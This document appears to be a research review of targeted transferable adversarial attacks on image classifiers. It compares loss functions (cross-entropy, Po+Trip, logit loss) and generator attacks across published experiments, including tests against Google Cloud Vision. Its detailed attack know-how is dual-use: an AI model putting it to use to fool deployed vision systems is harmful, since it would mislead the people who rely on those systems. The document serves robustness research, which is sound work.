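Li and colleagues support their account with two plots, each averaged over the first ten images of the usual test set and covering 20 steps. The first shows the size of the gradient relative to the first step, which falls with cross-entropy and grows slightly with the Poincaré distance, their replacement loss. The second shows the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the last few steps, the similarity is very high with cross-entropy and lower with the Poincaré distance.

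The first plot shows directly that the gradient shrinks, but the second is weaker evidence for noise curing. Li and colleagues write that the similarity stays high in the standard momentum attack even though that attack rescales the gradients. Rescaling removes the effect of shrinking, so shrinking cannot explain the similarity that remains. The comparison between the standard attack and their own may also change both the loss and the momentum. If their attack ran as listed, it did not normalise its gradients, so as they grew, the newest step would get more weight.

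The similarity between successive perturbations needs careful interpretation. If "perturbation" means the whole change made to the image so far, the similarity rises in any long run because each step adds a smaller share of the total. Even if all 20 steps were equal in length and unrelated in direction, the perturbations after steps 19 and 20 would have a similarity of about 0.97.

A steady direction isn't necessarily harmful, either. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports that with momentum the gradients become much more consistent within a few rounds, and gives this as a reason momentum improves attacks. Li and colleagues accept that consistency helps non-targeted attacks, which only have to move away from the true class, but argue that a targeted attack has to settle into a minimum and needs more freedom to change direction.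 This is plausible, but their plots show only that the perturbations are similar, not that the similarity reduces transfer.

Weng and colleagues' curves are also evidence that the signs of the update do not become completely fixed. At the usual step size and perturbation budget, a fixed pattern of signs would push every colour value to its limit within 16 steps, after which neither the image nor the logits could change. But the logits kept falling, so the attack was still changing the image, and the pattern can have been only partly fixed in these runs.

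Diverse inputs may be one reason cross-entropy stops improving the attack, because the surrogate assigns the target a higher probability on some versions of the image than on others. A version that leaves 10% of the probability to other classes produces derivatives about a thousand times larger than one that leaves 0.01%. If the gradients are summed without normalisation, the gradient from the 10% version could outweigh many earlier ones, whenever it occurs in the run.

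The clearest evidence that momentum isn't the whole explanation comes from an experiment without it. Zhao and colleagues attacked from random noise with no perturbation budget, and left out momentum because earlier work had found that it hurt performance in that setting. Cross-entropy still did worse than the logit loss, with 69.3% against 84.1% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 54.1% against 74.2% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. Early gradients could not have outweighed later ones here, because the attack kept no running total of gradients. The setting is unusual, though, and momentum may still account for some of the difference in ordinary attacks.

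### Rounding error

Ozbulak and colleagues argue that taking the sign of the gradient cannot fix the problem with cross-entropy, because once the surrogate is confident in the target, the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent. The computer then stores it as zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, the colour value doesn't change. They put the limit at roughly $10^{-8}$ in single precision (32 bits per number) and $10^{-16}$ in double precision (64 bits).

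Their measurements stop well short of those limits. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50 for up to 100 iterations, and the average confidence in the target ended above 90%. Their theorem approximates the gradient as zero whenever confidence is above 90%, but at 90% the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is still −0.1, a tenth of its largest possible size.

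Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate the margin at which $e^{-m}$, and with it the rival's probability, rounds to zero. This margin is about 16.6 in half precision (16 bits), 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision. At 103, $e^{-m}$ is near $10^{-45}$, far smaller than Ozbulak and colleagues' $10^{-8}$. Both figures can be right because computers store numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. With two classes in single precision, $p_t$ rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17, and the derivative for the target's logit becomes zero. The rival's derivative stays nonzero up to 103. Between these two margins, the computed gradient still pushes the rival's logit down but no longer pushes the target's logit up.

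Rounding can ruin an attack on some networks. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a non-targeted attack, with full knowledge of the network, on a defended network trained on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10. The cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every colour value, and dividing the logits by a constant before softmax restored the attack. Yu and Xu found that most of this network's margins were in the thousands, well beyond the single-precision limit. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test of the same defence, in which the network kept 79.1% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but only 40.1% when the attack rescaled the logits.

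The typical plateau in Weng and colleagues' results, at a margin of about 10, occurs long before single-precision rounding becomes a problem. With two classes, a margin of 10 leaves the rival a probability of 0.000045, and the rounding error in $1-p_t$ would be less than 0.1% of its value. Rounding could matter if an attack ran in half precision, where $p_t$ would already round to 1, or for any images with margins well above the average.

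Yu and colleagues argue that errors too small to turn the gradient into zero can still mislead an attack. Their 2025 analysis includes the case of a targeted attack that has already succeeded on the surrogate. If $c$ is the factor by which the attacker multiplies the logits and $z_r$ is the strongest rival's logit, they bound the relative error by

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{c\,(1-p_t)\,\lvert\nabla_x (z_t - z_r)\rvert},$$

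where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ depends on the number format and is $2^{-23}$ in single precision. The bound grows as $p_t$ approaches 1, so a saturated attack is the most exposed to rounding. They choose $c$ afresh at each step to keep the bound low. However, they tested only non-targeted attacks on known networks and acknowledge that they ran no targeted experiments.

An earlier result casts doubt on rounding as the main cause at ordinary margins. Yu and Xu attacked a CIFAR-10 network with margins below 10, using half, single and double precision. The ordinary attack did almost equally well in all three. Rescaling the logits also had a similar effect in each, except that the gradient became zero at different points. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision isn't worth the extra computation. Double precision reduces rounding error by a factor of hundreds of millions compared with single precision.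 If rounding had been weakening the attack, double precision should have strengthened it and made rescaling less helpful.

### The direction of the gradient

Rescaling the logits also changes the gradient's direction. To see this, separate the part of the pixel gradient that sets its overall size from the rest:

$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{i\neq t} q_i \nabla_x z_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k\neq t} e^{z_k}}.$$

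The factor $1-p_t$ shrinks as the target's probability rises, but taking the sign removes this factor and leaves the weights $q_i$. Each $q_i$ is rival $i$'s share of the probability not assigned to the target, and it depends only on the rivals' logits.

In the example, dog has 98% of the rivals' probability whether the aeroplane logit is 1 or 6. Raising the target logit doesn't change the rivals' relative weights in the gradient, however far the attack has saturated. Those weights change when the rivals' logits move relative to one another. If the attack pushes the dog logit down to 0, level with teapot, the two rivals have equal weight and the gradient changes direction.

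On ImageNet, cross-entropy could repeatedly push down the strongest rival classes only for others to take their place, so part of each step goes into suppressing the new leaders. Random resizing may add to this turnover, because a different rival may lead on each resized version of the image. The logit loss uses only $\nabla_x z_t$, so each step is aimed at raising the target logit. By this account, cross-entropy falls behind because it keeps working to increase the target's margin over whichever classes are currently strongest.

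The evidence for this is indirect. Zhao and colleagues also tried the C&W loss, introduced by Carlini and Wagner in 2017. It maximises the difference between the target's logit and the highest other logit, and its gradient does not shrink as the target's probability nears 1. Yet it transferred consistently worse than the logit loss, and in the early steps it did worse even than cross-entropy. A gradient that keeps its size is therefore not enough for good transfer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes may interfere with raising the target's logit.

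By contrast, Yu and Xu's non-targeted attack on a known network became slightly stronger when they rescaled the logits so that more rival classes contributed to the gradient. The network's remaining accuracy changed by about one percentage point. Involving more rivals may help an attack find the weakest boundary of a known network without helping it build features that other networks recognise. Both results suggest that the choice of rivals matters, but neither experiment measured how the gradient's direction changed during a targeted transfer attack.

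The gradient's direction also makes it harder to attribute the plateau to vanishing gradients. Weng and colleagues get much better transfer by dividing the logits by a constant before softmax, and they attribute this to delayed saturation. But in the example, dividing by 5 also changes the gradient's direction, reducing dog's share of the rivals' weight from 98% to 69% and raising teapot's from 2% to 31%. An improvement after rescaling could therefore come from delayed saturation or from the change in direction. Running cross-entropy in double precision and normalising each gradient would better separate the two explanations, because neither rounding nor the size of earlier gradients could then explain a plateau at a margin of 10.

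## Does replacing cross-entropy with a Poincaré distance and a triplet loss help?

Li and colleagues designed the Po+Trip loss to correct two faults they saw in cross-entropy. They blamed its shrinking gradient for noise curing, and they noted that earlier targeted attacks moved an image toward the target class without also requiring it to move away from its original class. In their own 20-step test, the new loss raised success on unseen networks by almost nine points. In longer tests by other groups, it did better than cross-entropy with some surrogates and worse with others, while the logit loss beat both in almost every case.

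### The Poincaré distance

The Poincaré ball is a model of hyperbolic geometry that fits an infinite space inside a ball of radius 1. The distance between two points $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|_2^2}{(1-\|u\|_2^2)(1-\|v\|_2^2)}\right).$$

The distance grows without limit as either point nears the edge, because that point's factor in the denominator approaches zero. A point at radius 0.9 is 2.9 from the centre, one at 0.99 is 5.3 away, and one at 0.999 is 7.6. Li and colleagues chose this distance so that the gradient would grow as the image approached the target class, where the cross-entropy gradient shrinks.

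To use the distance as a loss, they had to place both the target label and the logits inside the ball. The label is a list with a 1 for the target class and a 0 for every other class. This puts it exactly on the edge, infinitely far from everything else. They therefore subtract a small constant, $\xi = 0.0001$, from each entry and replace negative results with 0, which moves the label to 0.9999. They bring the logits inside by dividing them by the sum of their absolute values, the $\ell_1$ norm:

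$$u = \frac{z}{\|z\|_1}, \qquad v = \max\{y_t - \xi,\, 0\}, \qquad L_{Po} = d(u,v).$$

Zhao and colleagues restate the loss with a constant of 0.00001 and do not specify the norm. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of attacks on unseen models, give the original constant and the $\ell_1$ norm. The norm cannot be Euclidean, because that would put every image's logits on the edge of the Poincaré ball and make the formula divide by zero.

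The choice of constant hardly matters. At large distances, the loss is approximately

$$L_{Po} \approx \log\frac{4\|u-v\|_2^2}{1-\|u\|_2^2} - \log(1-\|v\|_2^2).$$

The constant $\xi$ mostly affects the last term, which does not depend on the image, so making $\xi$ ten times smaller adds about 2.3 to the loss but leaves its gradient almost unchanged.

### Do the logits ever get near the edge?

With 1,000 classes, the normalised logits probably stay close to the centre of the ball. Suppose the target's logit is 20 and all the others are 1 or −1. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values, 1,019, gives the target a coordinate of 0.020 and puts the point 0.037 from the centre. To get near the edge, the attack would have to make almost all the other logits negligible compared with the target's.

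In this example, raising the target logit from 1 to 20 lowers the loss only from 9.90 to 9.87. Near the centre, the loss is roughly

$$L_{Po} \approx \text{constant} - \frac{2z_t}{\|z\|_1}.$$

The attack therefore increases the target's share of the total size of the logits by raising the target logit and moving the others towards zero, whether they are positive or negative. The rapid growth of distance near the edge, which was the reason for choosing this geometry, has almost no effect.

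Published measurements fit this account. Zhao and colleagues found that the Po+Trip loss stayed almost constant during an attack. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) reports the same for the Poincaré loss in model inversion, a different task that tries to reconstruct images like a network's training data. In those runs, the target logit levelled off, as it did with cross-entropy, and the gradient shrank more than it did with a margin loss.

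Li and colleagues measured a mildly growing gradient over 20 steps, but this could have happened without the logits approaching the edge, because the gradient near the centre also grows when the logits become smaller overall.

### Pushing the image away from its original class

A triplet loss compares one item's distance from something it should resemble with its distance from something it should not. Li and colleagues compare the altered image's logits with the target label $y_t$ and the original label $y_o$:

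$$L_{Trip} = \big[D(z,y_t) - D(z,y_o) + \gamma\big]_+, \qquad D(z,y) = 1 - \frac{|z\cdot y|}{\|z\|_2\,\|y\|_2}.$$

The brackets with a plus sign set negative values to zero. $D$ is an angular distance, which depends on the direction of the logit vector but not its length. The full loss is $L_{Po} + \lambda L_{Trip}$, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.007$. Li and colleagues' text lists the clean image's logits as one of the three inputs, but their formula uses the altered image's logits. The formula must be right, since the clean image's logits never change and would give the attack no gradient.

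Because each label has a single nonzero entry, the term simplifies to

$$L_{Trip} = \left[\frac{|z_o| - |z_t|}{\|z\|_2} + \gamma\right]_+.$$

The triplet term becomes zero once the target's logit exceeds the original class's by 0.7% of the length of the logit vector. In the example above, that length is about 37, so a lead of 0.26 is enough. Most attacks reach this lead on the surrogate early in the run. After that, the term doesn't widen the lead further, and it has an effect only when the lead falls below the threshold again, perhaps on one randomly resized copy of the image.

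The absolute values have another consequence. An original-class logit of −5 counts the same as one of 5, so the term moves that logit towards zero and never makes it strongly negative. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, describe this as pushing the logits at right angles to the original label. Their own loss pushes directly against it:

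$$L = -(z_t - 0.2\,z_o).$$

The original class often returns when an altered image reaches the victim model. In one example, ResNet-50 was 96% confident that a photograph showed a bulbul, a type of songbird. An attack aimed at the class "church" reduced this confidence to zero, but Inception-v3 still gave the bulbul 87%. An attacker who checked only the surrogate, ResNet-50, would wrongly conclude that the original class had gone.

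A result with Inception-v3 as the surrogate suggests that this recovery does cause some failures. Cross-entropy succeeded on DenseNet-121 for 4.2% of images with the targets that the surrogate considered least likely and 2.1% with the usual ones, even though the least likely targets should be the hardest to reach. Zeng and colleagues examined the victims' outputs and found that the original class returned less often with the least likely targets.

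Adding a push against the original class to the logit loss also seems to help a little. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, Zeng and colleagues' method reached 48.1%, compared with 42.6% for the logit loss alone. However, the last quarter of their run also suppresses other rival classes, so pushing against the original class may account for only part of the gain.

### The original results

Li and colleagues tested their loss on six ordinary networks, three from the Inception family and three ResNets of different depths. They held out each network in turn as the victim and computed the perturbations on the averaged logits of the other five, so the surrogates always included two networks from the victim's family. The attacks ran for 20 steps of 0.8 with a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives average targeted success in per cent, first on the surrogates and then on the held-out victim.

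| Loss | Diverse inputs: surrogates / victim | Translation smoothing: surrogates / victim |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.2 / 29.1 | 80.4 / 30.6 |
| Poincaré distance | 85.2 / 35.9 | 84.9 / 38.3 |
| Po+Trip | 88.2 / 38.0 | 86.3 / 39.4 |

Most of the improvement on the victim models came from the Poincaré distance. The triplet loss added only 2.1 points with diverse inputs and 1.1 with translation smoothing, though it helped on all six victims in both settings.

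Li and colleagues also counted how many altered images the victim model still classified correctly. The Poincaré distance alone increased both the share assigned to the target class and the share still classified correctly. They suggest that the attack found points in the target class close to the boundary with the original class. Adding the triplet term reduced the number of images still classified correctly. Some of these images moved to the target class, which fits the small rise in targeted success, but others may have moved to a third class.

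The loss made less difference against networks trained to resist attacks. Li and colleagues held out one of three such networks at a time and used the other eight models as surrogates. With diverse inputs, no loss achieved a success rate above 1.5%. With translation smoothing, Po+Trip raised the success rates on the three networks from 13.7%, 10.4% and 6.1% to 18.1%, 14.6% and 8.4%.

The surrogate results in the table suggest that these attacks had not converged. With cross-entropy, almost a fifth of the images failed to reach the target class even on the networks used to compute them. Some of Po+Trip's advantage on the victim networks may therefore have come from converging faster.

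### Longer runs reverse the ranking

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same six network designs, but combined momentum, translation smoothing and diverse inputs and used a step size of 2. After 20 steps, cross-entropy averaged 51.6% on the held-out victims. This was higher than any average Li and colleagues obtained with Po+Trip, so the changes in set-up mattered more than the change of loss.

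Po+Trip was still ahead at 20 steps, with a success rate of 56.8%, but by 100 steps it had fallen behind, with 84.4% against 87.7% for cross-entropy. The order reversed on all six victims, so one unusual network cannot explain the result. Po+Trip's original advantage appears to depend on stopping early, at least when the victim resembles the surrogates. However, the final gap is small, and success rates above 80% left little room for any loss to do much better than the others.

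An ensemble attack on networks of different designs is harder. Zeng and colleagues used three of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 as surrogates and attacked the fourth, running each attack for 200 steps. Po+Trip averaged 50.6%, cross-entropy 58.0% and the logit loss 65.0%. Po+Trip was the weakest on every target network, trailing cross-entropy by 12.5 points on VGG-16. Zhao and colleagues had also found it the worst in some such cases, and Weng and colleagues ranked it last.

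### With one surrogate, the result depends on the network

Po+Trip does better than cross-entropy in attacks computed on ResNet-50 alone. Three groups compared the two, and the table gives their success rates in per cent, with cross-entropy first.

| Surrogate → victim | Zhao and colleagues, 300 steps | Weng and colleagues, 300 steps | Zeng and colleagues, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 42.6 / 54.7 | 42.7 / 54.8 | 44.9 / 57.5 |
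| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 30.4 / 34.4 | 29.1 / 34.7 | 30.5 / 36.3 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 4.1 / 5.9 | 4.6 / 7.8 | 3.9 / 7.1 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 19.4 / 14.7 | 18.4 / 15.0 | 19.0 / 15.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 10.9 / 7.7 | 10.9 / 8.6 | 11.3 / 9.2 |

All three groups found that, on these pairs, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy when the source model was ResNet-50 and lost to it when the source was DenseNet-121. With VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as the source, both losses did too badly for a useful comparison. Across all twelve of Zhao and colleagues' pairs, the average success rate after 300 steps was 10.8% for Po+Trip and 9.9% for cross-entropy.

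From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two losses were about level at 20 steps, with 26.7% for Po+Trip and 26.9% for cross-entropy, and Po+Trip took the lead later. In the ensemble test, Po+Trip led early and then fell behind. Its ranking therefore depends on both the number of steps and the surrogate.

Which loss works better also depends on how difficult the target is. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the class that ranked second among the predictions for the original image, cross-entropy had a higher success rate than Po+Trip (89.9% against 82.6%). For the lowest-ranked class, Po+Trip did better than cross-entropy (38.2% against 25.1%), and the logit loss did better than both (52.8%). The exact differences between cross-entropy and Po+Trip are uncertain because Weng and colleagues got much lower cross-entropy results in the same experiment.

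Zhao and colleagues also tested the losses on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service, using images computed on four networks. Out of 100 images, the service returned the target label for 8 with Po+Trip, 7 with cross-entropy and 18 with the logit loss. It stopped returning the original label for 44 of the Po+Trip images and 51 of the cross-entropy images. Po+Trip was therefore no better than cross-entropy at removing the original class, despite its triplet term, though the sample is too small to show that it was worse.

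In a more recent benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), Po+Trip transferred worse than the logit loss, although Wang, Ge and colleagues write that it improves on standard logit-based losses. In 300-step attacks from ResNet-50, Po+Trip averaged 11.6% success and the logit loss 14.8%, including success on the surrogate itself. Over the other twelve models and defences, the averages were 4.3% and 11.2%. Po+Trip transferred worse even though it fitted the surrogate better, succeeding on it every time, compared with 57.2% of the time for the logit loss. By default, this benchmark adds momentum but no random transformation when comparing losses, which may explain why both rates are so low.

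### The logit margin still levels off

The logit margin still plateaus with Po+Trip, which was meant to prevent this. When Weng and colleagues measured the margin on ResNet-50, it rose quickly and then levelled off only slightly later than with cross-entropy. After the peak, the target's logit and those of the highest-scoring other classes fell together. Weng and colleagues link the slightly later plateau to Po+Trip's somewhat better transfer from this network.

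The formulas show why the margin can stop growing. Doubling every logit doubles the margin but doesn't change the Poincaré term, which divides the logits by their total size. The triplet term doesn't change either, because it depends only on angles. Scaling up all the logits therefore doesn't lower the Po+Trip loss, whereas it still lowers cross-entropy slightly when the target logit is already the largest. To lower the Poincaré term, the attack has to change the logits' relative sizes.

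### Does the attack overshoot?

Zhao and colleagues argue that Po+Trip gets poor ensemble results because its growing gradient makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots the minima of the loss. They expect the problem to be worst with an ensemble of different networks, whose combined loss changes less smoothly from one image to the next.

This explanation doesn't apply to the attacks in these tests, because they take the gradient's sign, so growing gradients cannot make the steps longer. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) notes that only the gradient's direction matters in sign-based attacks, not its scale. The explanation would work for an attack that moved each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

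Gradient size could still affect momentum. Li and colleagues' algorithm adds raw gradients to the running total, and Zeng and colleagues print the update in the same way, so later gradients count for more if they are larger. With a decay factor of 1 and gradients that grow by 2% per step, the total points in the same direction as it would with constant-size gradients and a decay factor of about 0.98. The attack would change direction more readily, which might make it less stable, but its steps would not be longer. Zhao and colleagues' printed formula normalises every gradient, which would remove this effect.

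Their other experiments do not support overshooting either. If the steps were too large, smaller ones should help, but all three losses did slightly better with larger steps. A diverse ensemble might respond differently, so testing smaller steps there would be fairer. In their test from random noise, with no perturbation budget and no momentum, Po+Trip reached 88.1% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, ahead of both other losses, and 67.8% on VGG-16, ahead of cross-entropy but behind the logit loss. The starting noise contains no object, so the gains over cross-entropy probably have little to do with pushing the image away from its original class.

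The direction of the gradient is a more likely cause of the problem. In the earlier example with a target logit of 20, the Poincaré term pushes each of the other 999 logits towards zero about 2% as hard as it raises the target logit. Each push is weak, but there are many of them, and most act on classes unrelated to the image. Networks of different designs may respond very differently to these changes, which could explain why the loss does worst on a diverse ensemble. No published test has separated this effect from momentum, and the effect does not explain why Po+Trip helps on ResNet-50 but not on DenseNet-121.

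## Why does maximising the target's raw score work so well?

The Po+Trip loss acts on all 1,000 logits at once. The logit loss, which Zhao and colleagues proposed instead, uses only the target's:

$$L_{Logit} = -z_t$$

Minimising this loss makes the target's raw score as high as possible, whatever happens to the other classes' scores. The C&W loss had already used logits in 2017, but Zhao and colleagues write that nobody had recognised how well this simpler version transfers.

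### A constant gradient

The derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial z_i} = 0 \quad (i \neq t).$$

In the earlier example, raising the aeroplane logit from 1 to 6 shrank its cross-entropy derivative from −0.953 to −0.121. With the logit loss, the derivative is −1 at every logit value. Weng and colleagues show that the gradient with respect to the features, one layer further back, is $-W_t$, the negative of the target's weight vector. This vector never changes, so every step pushes the features in the same direction. With cross-entropy, that direction shifts whenever one rival class overtakes another.

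The gradient with respect to the pixels, $-\nabla_x z_t$, depends on how the surrogate's earlier layers respond to the current image. It therefore varies from step to step, as the image and its random resizing change.

In the runs where cross-entropy quickly approached zero, Zhao and colleagues also plotted the other two losses, along with the size of the gradient and the target's logit. They divided each loss and gradient by its value at the first step to put the three losses on one scale. The logit loss fell throughout the run, its gradient stayed relatively large, and the target's logit ended very high. The logit loss is the target's logit with a minus sign, so its loss and logit curves are the same evidence.

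These plots do not show that a large gradient is what makes the attack work. A comparison by Weng and colleagues suggests that it is not. They divided the logits by a constant $T$ before computing cross-entropy. When $T$ is very large, softmax gives each of the $N$ classes a probability near $1/N$, and the derivatives become

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} \approx -\frac{1}{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{NT}.$$

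With 1,000 classes, cross-entropy with $T = 100$ pushes each other class down only 1/999 as hard as it pulls the target up, so it closely resembles the logit loss divided by $T$. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it reached 72.3% after 300 steps, and the logit loss reached 71.8%. Its first gradient is about a hundred times smaller, but this difference has no effect because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. Both losses put nearly all their weight on the target for the whole run. Neither gradient shrinks much during the run, so the comparison cannot rule out that a shrinking gradient does some harm through momentum.

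### Results from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121

The table shows the targeted transfer success rate of the logit loss, in per cent, after 20, 100 and 300 steps. The last column shows Zhao and colleagues' 300-step result for cross-entropy.

| Surrogate → victim | Zhao and colleagues | Weng and colleagues | Cross-entropy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 | 31.4 / 64.0 / 71.8 | 42.6 |
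| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 | 23.8 / 55.0 / 62.4 | 30.4 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 | 3.1 / 8.6 / 10.9 | 4.1 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 | 17.4 / 38.6 / 43.5 | 19.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 13.5 / 35.3 / 38.7 | 13.7 / 33.8 / 37.8 | 10.9 |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 2.7 / 6.9 / 7.6 | 2.3 / 6.6 / 7.5 | 3.5 |

After 300 steps, the logit loss beat cross-entropy on all six pairs, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6. The factor was largest for transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, where cross-entropy had gained only 0.1 points after step 100. Most of the logit loss's improvement also came within 100 steps, but on the easiest pair it gained another 9.2 points after that, about three times as much as cross-entropy did. Inception-v3 remained hard to attack with either loss.

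Zhao and colleagues found that both losses made the surrogate almost completely confident in the target, so an attacker who looked only at the surrogate would miss the difference between them. On the victim, the logit loss gave the target much higher confidence and a better rank among the predictions than the other loss did, and the gap widened with more iterations.

### The loss and the extra steps depend on each other

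The results from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 make it possible to compare the effect of a longer run with the effect of a new loss.

| Loss | 20 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 42.6% |
| Logit loss | 29.3% | 72.5% |

Running cross-entropy for longer adds 15.7 points, and switching to the logit loss at 20 steps adds 2.4. Making both changes adds 45.6 points, 27.5 more than the 18.1 they would add if they worked independently. About 60% of the improvement therefore appears only when an attack has both the new loss and the extra steps.

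There is no single correct way to divide the improvement between the extra steps and the new loss, because their shares depend on which change comes first. Adding steps to the old attack first gains 15.7 points, and then changing the loss gains another 29.9. Changing the loss first gains only 2.4 points, and then adding the steps gains 43.2.

The effect also appears when success is measured in odds (successes per failure) instead of percentage points. The extra steps alone multiply the odds by 2.0, and the loss alone multiplies them by 1.1. If the two changes acted independently, together they would multiply the odds by about 2.3, but they actually multiply them by 7.2. Other model pairs show the same pattern. The part of the gain that requires both changes is 25.6 percentage points from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 and 20.2 from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. In Weng and colleagues' runs, it is 24.7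 points on the easiest pair.

The likely reason the two losses differ little in a 20-step run is that cross-entropy raises the target's logit almost as strongly as the logit loss does until cross-entropy saturates. The run ends before the later difference can grow much.

This may also explain why researchers overlooked the logit loss. Anyone who tried it for 20 steps on this pair would have seen a gain of about two points, close to the sampling error for 1,000 images. If they had run cross-entropy for 300 steps instead, the success rate would have levelled off with the attack still failing on more than half the images.

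The pattern disappears when the victim resembles the surrogates. In the easy ensemble test, the logit loss's lead over cross-entropy shrank from 6.2 points at 20 steps to 0.4 at 100. Almost all of the gain came from the extra steps rather than the choice of loss. A modest margin on the surrogates is probably enough for the attack to transfer to such a similar victim.

### Comparison with trained generators

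When Zhao and colleagues tested the logit loss, the most successful targeted attack was TTP, which *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) had just introduced. TTP trains a network, called a generator, for each target class. Once trained, the generator can produce a perturbation for any photograph in a single forward pass.

Training requires 50,000 photographs of any kind, about 1,300 of the target class, and a surrogate whose weights stay fixed. At each training step, the generator alters a batch of photographs, and the surrogate processes both these and real images of the target class. The generator learns to make the surrogate's outputs match, by minimising

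$$L = D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q) + D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P').$$

$P'$ denotes the outputs on altered photographs, $Q$ denotes the outputs on real images of the target, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Naseer and colleagues add the same loss for rotated, cropped or recoloured photographs, and a third term that matches how similar the images within a batch are to one another.

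Naseer and colleagues designed TTP this way because they thought it was a basic weakness of iterative attacks to follow the surrogate's class boundaries, which differ from network to network. They go further on the page that accompanies their code, writing that optimising on a single image "inherently lacks the ability to model global perturbations", by which they mean patterns typical of the whole target class.

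Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with the logit loss on their usual images, using ten target classes that Naseer and colleagues had chosen. Both attacks used either ResNet-50 or four ResNets of different depths as surrogates. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent.

| Perturbation budget | Surrogate → victim | TTP | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 75.9 |
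| 16 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| 16 | Four ResNets → DenseNet-121 | 92.9 | 99.4 |
| 16 | Four ResNets → VGG-16 | 89.6 | 97.7 |
| 8 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 37.5 | 44.5 |
| 8 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| 8 | Four ResNets → DenseNet-121 | 63.2 | 92.6 |
| 8 | Four ResNets → VGG-16 | 66.2 | 87.0 |

At the usual budget of 16, TTP was 4 to 6 points better with one surrogate, and the logit loss was 6 to 8 points better with four. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra surrogates help TTP less because it already learns good features of the target class from its training images with one surrogate.

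With a single surrogate, halving the budget reversed the order on DenseNet-121 and produced a tie on VGG-16. With four surrogates, the logit loss led by 20 to 30 points. Zhao and colleagues had expected this because TTP generates clearer patterns of the target class, and a smaller budget leaves less room for them. But they do not say whether they trained new generators for the smaller budget. If they reused generators trained at a budget of 16 and clipped the output, some of TTP's decline would come from that mismatch.

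Ten classes are also a small and possibly easy sample. When Naseer and colleagues increased the number of targets from 10 to 100, TTP's success rate with ResNet-50 as the source model fell from 81.6% to 77.5% on DenseNet-121 and from 78.2% to 69.6% on VGG-19. The logit loss's success rate might well drop too, since it was 62.7% on VGG-16 with the usual assigned targets.

In slides for a 2022 talk, Zhao and colleagues describe iterative attacks as lightweight but slow, and generators as heavy but fast. Training one generator takes 20 passes over 50,000 photographs and their transformed copies, or about two million gradient computations on the surrogate. A 300-step attack could alter about 6,700 images with the same number of computations. The generator would also work for only one target class. An attacker with a few photographs therefore has little reason to train one, but someone who wants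 millions of photographs classified as the same target might.

### Did generators beat iterative attacks sixteenfold?

Naseer and colleagues state in their abstract that TTP is 16 times better than an iterative attack on individual images. The figure comes from attacks on a wide version of ResNet-50 with VGG-19 as the surrogate. TTP reached 32.63%, while Po+Trip, the best iterative attack they tested in that setting, reached 2.01%.

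The TTP paper does not give the number of steps for Po+Trip, but states that earlier attacks were run with the original researchers' default settings or code. Li and colleagues' default for Po+Trip was 20 steps, so the sixteenfold advantage is very probably over a 20-step attack. Zhao and colleagues also describe the TTP paper's iterative results as coming from limited iterations.

TTP's advantage also depends on the choice of networks. In Naseer and colleagues' main comparison, the highest ratio of TTP's success rate to Po+Trip's for any pair is sixteen. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the ratio is about four (81.6% for TTP and 19.4% for Po+Trip). In Zhao and colleagues' later test on the same pair, TTP's lead shrank to less than four points against an attack that used the logit loss and a long run.

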